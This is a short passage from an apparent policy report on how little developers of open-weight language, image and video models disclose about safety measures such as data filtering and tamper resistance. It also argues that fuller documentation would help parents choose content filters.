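Developers disclose little about most of these measures. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. The reports for six families mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing it afterwards. Of the reports for six image and video models, only those for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned selecting data for safety, in one to three sentences each. Developers may have done more than they reported, but users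 can't tell.

Because prevention can't be relied on once weights are public, the Singapore Consensus now treats societal resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and respond to misuse, as a separate research area. It describes the science for image-based abuse as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are getting developers to adopt common standards and making safeguards that users can't easily remove.

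Better documentation would help people who set their own limits even if it made no model harder to misuse. If a developer said that it had filtered nudity from the training data but not gore, parents could choose a filter that catches gore instead of a second nudity filter, which would mostly raise false alarms.
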